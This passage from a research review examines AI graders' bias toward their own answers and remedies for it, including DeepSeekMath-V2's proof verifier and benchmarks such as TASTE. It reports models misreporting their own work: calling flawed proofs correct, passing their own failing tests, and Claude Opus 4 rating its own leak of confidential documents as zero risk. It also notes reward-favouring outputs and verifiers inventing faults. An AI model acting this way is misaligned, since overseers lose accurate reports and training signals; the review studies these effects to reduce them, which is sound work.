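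Even a bonus that is equal across all the grader's own answers matters when their scores are compared with a fixed threshold or with the scores of another model's answers. If a developer keeps only answers that score at least 7, a bonus of 1 lets through every answer that deserves a 6. In a revision loop that stops at a certain score, the same bonus makes the model stop too early. If a group contains four answers by the grader and four equally good ones by another model, normalizing the scores within the group turns a bonus of any size into +1 for all the grader's answers and −1 for all the others, and the model can't learn from what the other model does better.

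Self-rewarding training mostly avoids this last problem because the highest- and lowest-scoring answers both come from the same model. Measurements of self-preference between different models are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's grades will harm its own training. That depends on whether the grader can correctly rank answers from a single model.

### Training a model to mark its own proofs

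When DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it made accurate grading of the model's own proofs part of the reward. Proofs fall between questions with an answer key and questions open to interpretation, because a proof is either valid or not, but there is no key to compare it with.

Shao and colleagues began by training a separate grader, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians marked a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier earned a higher reward the closer its mark s′ came to the expert's mark s:

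score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right mark while inventing faults. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the mark, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward. On proofs held back from training, the checking model's average score for the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks did not become less accurate.

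They then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs. When they asked this model to produce a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Khullar and colleagues saw something similar when models rated their own failing patches in the reply that contained them.

To correct it, the researchers had the writer follow each proof with a criticism and a mark, and rewarded both parts:

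reward = 0.76 × (verifier's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score reward for the writer's own mark) × (quality of its criticism)

The table shows the highest reward available in each case, when the reply follows the required format and the criticism gets full marks.

| Verifier's mark | Writer's own mark | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
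| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The writer gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and a much higher one for a correct proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix its errors before it finishes.

The trained writer could use its own marks. On 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the researchers ran 32 separate chains of revision per problem. The proofs the writer marked highest were clearly better than average, and average quality rose with more rounds of revision. Xu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4's translations.

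However, the verifier measured that improvement, and the writer began as a copy of the verifier, so the two may share blind spots. Automatic labels also replaced the human ones in the last two rounds of training. Better evidence comes from mathematicians, who marked the best proofs from a larger search in which a single model wrote and checked everything. They judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

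### Self-graded against outside rewards

Few experiments keep the task fixed and change only the source of the reward. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes close. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TextCraft-Synth, a set of tasks in which an agent breaks a goal into subtasks. A rubric for each subtask supplied part of the training signal, and the study varied the rubric's source and the grader that applied it. The outside grader was Kimi, a much stronger model.

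| Who wrote the rubric | Who applied it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent | 72.26% |
| Kimi | The agent | 71.41% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10% |
| The agent, trained to write rubrics | The agent | 74.84% |

The first three results differ by no more than chance variation between training runs, so self-grading did little or no harm here, perhaps because all the answers came from one model and any general leniency cancelled out. The best result came from rewarding the agent for rubrics that matched verified outcomes. Because this self-grading was checked against those outcomes, the result is weak evidence about tasks where no outcome can show which answer is correct.

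Without such a link, a model's own verdicts can become unreliable during training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on maths by rewarding it for agreeing with the most common of its own answers, a simple form of self-grading. At first it improved about as fast as models trained with the answer key. With longer training, the reward began to favour answers that were consistent but wrong. The derivation above predicts this, because rewarding agreement with the majority reinforces a mistake whenever most of the answers share it.

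A current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, may show a related problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't establish whether AI grades in training were the cause.

### How well graders judge research proposals

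Proofs are hard to check, but experts mostly agree on whether one is valid. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested graders on a less settled question, the quality of proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart. A model passes on a pair if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

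Before the discussion, even experts shared another researcher's preference only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident preferences after the discussion, and 77% for the 92 selected pairs. The 77% is an estimate, because the two proposals often came from different questions and no other researcher had scored both. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

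The models did much worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable, but all the models fell short of the human estimate. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring one proposal at a time. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

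Some errors were systematic. The instructions told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals came from the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs of this kind by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs, well below chance. Used as a training reward, such a grader would steadily favour proposals that stick closely to the prompt over those experts think are better.

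*TASTE* does not measure self-preference, because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair and any fixed bonus for its work would apply equally to both. But the shared authorship makes it a good model of training, where a grader has to rank several answers by one author. Fable 5 would reward the better proposal in 60 of 100 such pairs, compared with about 77 for human researchers.

A model that judges proposals poorly may still be good at research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, while a separate agent wrote the code. Models were scored on how much computing they needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The models could learn from the result of each experiment before designing the next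 one, while the graders in *TASTE* had only the text of the proposals.

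## Ways to reduce self-preference and how well they work

Developers can try to reduce self-preference by changing how the grader reaches its verdict, what it sees, what question it answers, or which model does the grading. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on verifiable tasks, where an answer key shows which verdicts are wrong. Remedies matter more on open-ended tasks, where developers can't replace the AI grader with a program that checks answers against a key.

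### Reasoning before the verdict

The easiest remedy is to have the grader write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, graders replied with a single letter and couldn't rework the problem first. The researchers then repeated the test with five of the graders reasoning step by step, for roughly 100 to 500 tokens on average. For longer reasoning, they used versions of matching Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. These wrote about 400 to 1,500 tokens.

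The table shows how often each grader preferred its own wrong answer to an opponent's right one, with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning.

| Grader | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% → 23% → 15% | 48% → 41% → 40% | 65% → 21% → 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% → 21% → 18% | 73% → 69% → 62% | 44% → 35% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% → 19% → 17% | 64% → 40% → 33% | 48% → 33% → 16% |
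| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% → 27% → 24% | 68% → 63% → 53% | 54% → 42% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% → 56% → 35% | 76% → 57% → 56% | 50% → 30% → 5% |

Every rate fell, though on MMLU, short reasoning lowered three of the five rates by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it helps less when the model has a fact wrong. The results for long reasoning are harder to interpret because the R1-trained models graded their own answers, so both the grader and the mistakes changed.

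*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the test of short reasoning with matched controls. It subtracted how often the grader voted for other models' wrong answers from how often the grader voted for its own wrong answers. The next table shows the difference in percentage points, without and with reasoning.

| Grader | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
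| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues measured how often graders voted for their own wrong answers, with and without reasoning. On MMLU, this raw rate rose with reasoning for four of the five graders, but its excess over the control fell for all five, from an average of 12.8 points to 2.7. The excess also fell on MBPP+, from 4.8 to 2.1, but rose on MATH500, from 2.1 to 8.5. The researchers call the effect of reasoning inconsistent and write that self-preference rose on MMLU overall, which their tables support only for the raw rate. The results with and without reasoning cover different numbers of examples (on MMLU, six to twelve times as many with reasoning), so some of these changes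 may come from the sample.

The rise on maths is consistent with graders repeating their own mistakes. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B gave its own wrong solutions 35.7% of the vote and other models' wrong solutions 38.5%. With reasoning, it gave its own 45.9% and other models' 27.5%. It got better at rejecting other models' mistakes and worse at rejecting its own, as we would expect if it solved the problem again and made the same error.

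More reasoning did not clearly reduce self-preference in newer graders either. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, whose rules a program can check. GPT-5's false-pass ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but the intervals were far too wide to show a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at low effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. Raising the effort further changed little.

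Khullar and colleagues tested whether changing the reasoning budget affects self-attribution bias, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 rating the security of unsafe code. They found no consistent effect, though longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, perhaps because it made the conversation less like the one in which the model had written the code.

All these tests used maths, factual questions, formatting rules or code. On open-ended prompts, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's output favoured itself slightly more than the ordinary version did, but the two models differed in training as well as in how much they reasoned.

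### How the measures differ

Reasoning can reduce a grader's errors and still make it look more biased. The figures below are invented.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts its own wrong answers | 60% | 30% |
| Accepts other models' wrong answers | 50% | 15% |
| Difference | 10 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues' measure resembles the first row, and by that standard reasoning halves self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' measure resembles the difference, and Pombal and colleagues use the ratio, so both would show more self-preference. A developer who wants fewer bad answers to pass should prefer the second grader, while one who wants to rank models fairly might prefer the first. The rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio could have happened this way, since its accuracy improved at the same time.

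Khullar and colleagues measure self-attribution bias, which involves no comparison with other models' answers, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the other three.

The two studies may also disagree partly because they treat answer order differently. With short reasoning, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers on MATH500 fell from 57% to 19% in Chen and colleagues' test, but only from 49.7% to 46.6% in Roytburg and colleagues' rerun. When the grader picks different winners in the two orders, Chen and colleagues count a tie, whereas Roytburg and colleagues average the verdicts, which gives the grader's own answer half a vote. If a grader picked its own answer in both orders for 20 of 100 pairs, the opponent's in both for 20, and whichever came first for the other 60, it would score 20% on Chen and colleagues' measure and 50% on Roytburg and colleagues'. Chen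 and colleagues' measure can therefore fall because a grader has become less consistent, even if it is no more accurate.

### Giving the job to other graders

A developer can avoid self-preference in the strict sense by using a grader that wrote none of the answers, but a grader from the same family as a model being graded is a poor choice. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to mark failed tests as passed for GPT-oss-120B, the only other model from its family in the study, as for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was 9.0 times as likely to do so for GPT-5 as for unrelated models. The two Claude models passed each other's failed tests 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as those of unrelated models.

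There may be no neutral grader when every model capable of grading is also being compared. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single grader with a jury of several models. Each member may favour its own answers, but has only one vote.

Majority voting can reduce self-preference when graders make their mistakes independently. If five such graders each passed 20% of failed answers, except that one passed 60% of its own, the panel would pass 11.9% of the biased grader's failed answers and 5.8% of those from models outside the panel. The gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 6. But if the same 20% of failed answers misled all five graders, the panel would still pass that 20%.

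Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five model families. The table compares each member's false-pass ratio when grading alone with the panel's ratio for that member's answers.

| Whose failures | IFEval: alone → panel | LiveCodeBench: alone → panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 → 1.10 | 20.15 → 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.78 → 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.34 → 0.48 |
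| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 → 1.19 | 0.83 → 0.95 |

The panel clearly lowered the ratio on code for every member except Qwen3-235B, but the changes on IFEval could all be due to chance.

The panel passed Gemma's failures 0.41 times as often as those of unrelated models, probably because Gemma's mistakes were easier to spot, so the low ratio does not show that the panel was fair to Gemma. Similarly, the ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 is not necessarily due to favouritism. GPT-5 had one of the five votes, so the panel could pass a failed test only if at least two other graders made the same mistake. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to GPT-5's mistakes being hard for every grader to find.

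Shared errors of this kind limit any panel. These five graders tended to mark the same failed criteria as passed on both benchmarks, although the IFEval result rests on only 60 items. Goel and colleagues found that strong models are growing more alike in their mistakes. If this continues, panels of strong models will correct fewer of those mistakes.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that panels work mainly by including accurate graders. They listed all 2,497 possible panels of two to six graders and related each panel's make-up to the average of its members' individual ratios. That average involves no voting, so it can't show what voting achieves. It was also higher in panels with more accurate members, as expected given that GPT-5 was both the most accurate grader on code and the one with the largest ratio.

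Researchers can also use disagreement among graders to find unreliable criteria. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference on IFEval by dropping the criteria on which the twelve graders agreed least. This removes close calls, where a slight bias can decide the verdict, but keeps criteria on which graders agree because they share a mistake. They did not test this on medical replies, where it would be a doubtful remedy. A rubric without its disputed criteria would be easier to apply but would leave out much of what makes the task open-ended.

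This study doesn't establish how panels affect self-preference on open-ended tasks, because a panel supplied the reference verdicts on HealthBench. A panel also can't correct a preference that all its members share, such as the one for machine-written product descriptions.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Grading in a fresh conversation removes the signs that the grader wrote the answer. In the patch experiment by Khullar and colleagues, graders working this way distinguished their own passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly. In a simulated office task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the conversation showed that it had just leaked them. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

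Khullar and colleagues note that asking for the grade in the same conversation is easy for developers and costs them less, because the model can reuse earlier computation. They also warn that developers may not notice the harm if they test the grader on patches by other models, since the bias mostly appears when it rates its own.

The same method should also work for open-ended tasks, removing the preference that models tended to show for their own short stories. But it does not reduce ordinary self-preference, such as that in Jin and colleagues' medical study, where the graders already worked in fresh conversations.

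Rewriting the answer goes further, because it also changes the style that might lead a grader to recognise or favour its own text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tried replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing whole answers, partly on multiple-choice questions about long passages. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the matched control to the unaltered answers to those questions, only Llama 4 Scout showed excess self-preference, of 6.5 points. The other two graders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had no self-preference that paraphrasing could remove.

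Rewriting answers has worked better in other studies. Removing comments and renaming variables eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's excess preference for its own programs, and rewriting AlpacaEval answers in a shared style lowered the DBG scores of four models by 30% to 62%. The method suits code best because researchers can rerun the tests to check that the program still behaves the same way. Paraphrasing an essay may make it better or worse, and it removes the original style even when the grader should be assessing it. On either kind of task, rewriting doesn't correct for mistakes that the grader shares.

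### Changing the grader itself

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers compare the activity in two sets of cases, such as verdicts with and without unjustified self-preference, and take the average difference as a direction v. During grading, they replace the activity h at some layer with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. An earlier paper by Roytburg and colleagues, *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), used steering to suppress self-preference.

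The choice of examples for building v is crucial, because most cases in which a grader preferred its own wrong answer may be questions that it found hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* warns that using all of these cases could produce a v that targets the grader's uncertainty instead of its self-preference. It would be better to start with examples in which the grader favoured its own wrong answer over matched controls. Tsui's experiment offers some related evidence that the approach can work. Subtracting one internal pattern helped Llama-3.1-8B recover from planted errors in its own replies, although the experiment tested error correction rather than grading.

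Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to a model. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained four models on 2,500 generated question-and-answer pairs of two kinds. In the first, the model had to assess options from stated facts, or say which option a feature belonged to. In the second, it assessed the same features once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one, to teach it to ignore which option had been chosen.

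The researchers used the memory test from their earlier work, in which a model matches features to a chosen and a rejected option. The table shows the gap between the two options for good features, where zero means no bias.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.321 | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 0.162 | 0.088 | 0.282 | 0.030 |
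| Training on facts only | 0.145 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Training on swapped choices only | 0.358 | 0.138 | 0.082 | 0.068 |
| Training on both | −0.068 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.006 |

Training on both kinds of examples reduced the size of the gap by 60% to 92%. Training only on the examples with swapped choices, which target the bias most directly, made it slightly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step helped three of them but quadrupled the gap for Qwen3-235B.

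For the second test, in which a model interprets neutral characteristics of chosen and rejected candidates, the abstract reports an improvement of 94.3% (the introduction gives 94.7%). This test leaves more to interpretation than the first, so the method apparently works on both kinds of task. But some of the training examples closely resemble the memory test. In both, the model must say which option a feature belongs to, so the models may have learned that format rather than lost a general bias. Zhuang and colleagues also did not test whether the trained models graded their own essays or programs more fairly, which a developer would need to know.

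### Changing the question

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found clearly more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading or direct scoring. They suggest that a grader recognises its own answer more easily when it sees a competing answer beside it. To save money, they ran this comparison only on the nine open-weight graders. Rubric errors also distorted the ranking of answers less. When a grader overrated its own losing answer on a rubric, 88% to 98% of these errors turned the loss into a tie, and the rest turned it into a win.

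Yang and colleagues had graders compare answers in pairs, but on separate dimensions of quality instead of overall. They reason that judging everything at once is demanding and encourages shortcuts, which narrower judgements should reduce. The idea comes from research on human decisions. Developers can apply it by changing only the prompt. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would take LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most self-preferring grader in their study, from 30.7 points to about 21.

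Their measure counts a pair only if the grader picks its own answer in both orders. Narrower questions could therefore lower the figure by making the grader less consistent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain without a check on grading skill.

Other results suggest that splitting the question does not reliably reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, graders of medical replies favoured themselves about equally whether or not they also scored five separate qualities. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when graders saw one criterion at a time than when they saw them all together. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a grader to excuse a failure.

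### Letting the grader check

If graders favour their own answers because they repeat their own mistakes, the most direct remedy is to give them evidence that doesn't come from the same model. For example, a grader can use search results to catch facts it has misremembered and failed tests to catch code it has misread.

Giving a grader evidence is not enough if it uses the evidence badly, as Gemma 3 12B did with Kumaran and colleagues' list of latitudes. Evidence may also add little when the grader can judge an answer just by reading it, as with Farrag's short programs. Evidence helped more in Xu and colleagues' translation study, where outside feedback led GPT-4 to correct errors it had overlooked.

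A grader with good tools could still show confirmation bias if it chooses what to check. Suppose a specification asks for all orders over £50. A model misreads this as £50 or more, so its program includes an order of exactly £50. When the same model later grades the program, it misreads the specification again and writes a test that requires that order to appear. The program passes, which looks like independent evidence that the misreading is correct. The program would fail if the person who wrote the specification had written the test.

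An experiment could separate the two effects by giving graders faulty programs, both their own and other models', first with tools to write and run tests, then with tests from an independent source. If graders wrongly passed more of their own programs than other models' when they wrote the tests, but not when the tests were independent, their choice of tests would be the problem. Tools could check an essay's dates and figures but not the originality of its argument, so they should help less as tasks become more open-ended.

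### Results by type of task

The table sorts the measured effects by type of task. An empty cell means that none of the measurements above covers that combination.

| Remedy | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | Fewer votes for own wrong answers. Excess over controls lower on facts and code, higher on maths. No clear gain for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
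| Panel of five families | GPT-5's ratio on code down from 20.15 to 4.18. No clear change on IFEval | |
| Dropping disputed criteria | Lower ratios on IFEval | |
| Fresh conversation | AUROC for own patches 0.99 instead of 0.89 | Removes the favour models tended to show their own stories |
| Rewriting the answer | Claude Haiku 4.5's excess on code gone | DBG scores 30% to 62% lower |
| Activation steering | Better recovery from planted maths errors, but not a grading test | |
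| Fine-tuning against choice-supportive bias | Memory gap 60% to 92% smaller | About 94% less bias in interpreting neutral features |
| Rubrics or direct scores instead of pairs | Less self-preference on IFEval | |
| Separate criteria or dimensions | Slightly more self-preference on IFEval | 31.5% less on AlpacaEval, no change on medical replies |
| Outside evidence | Little gain on short programs | Better revisions of translations, with self-preference not measured |
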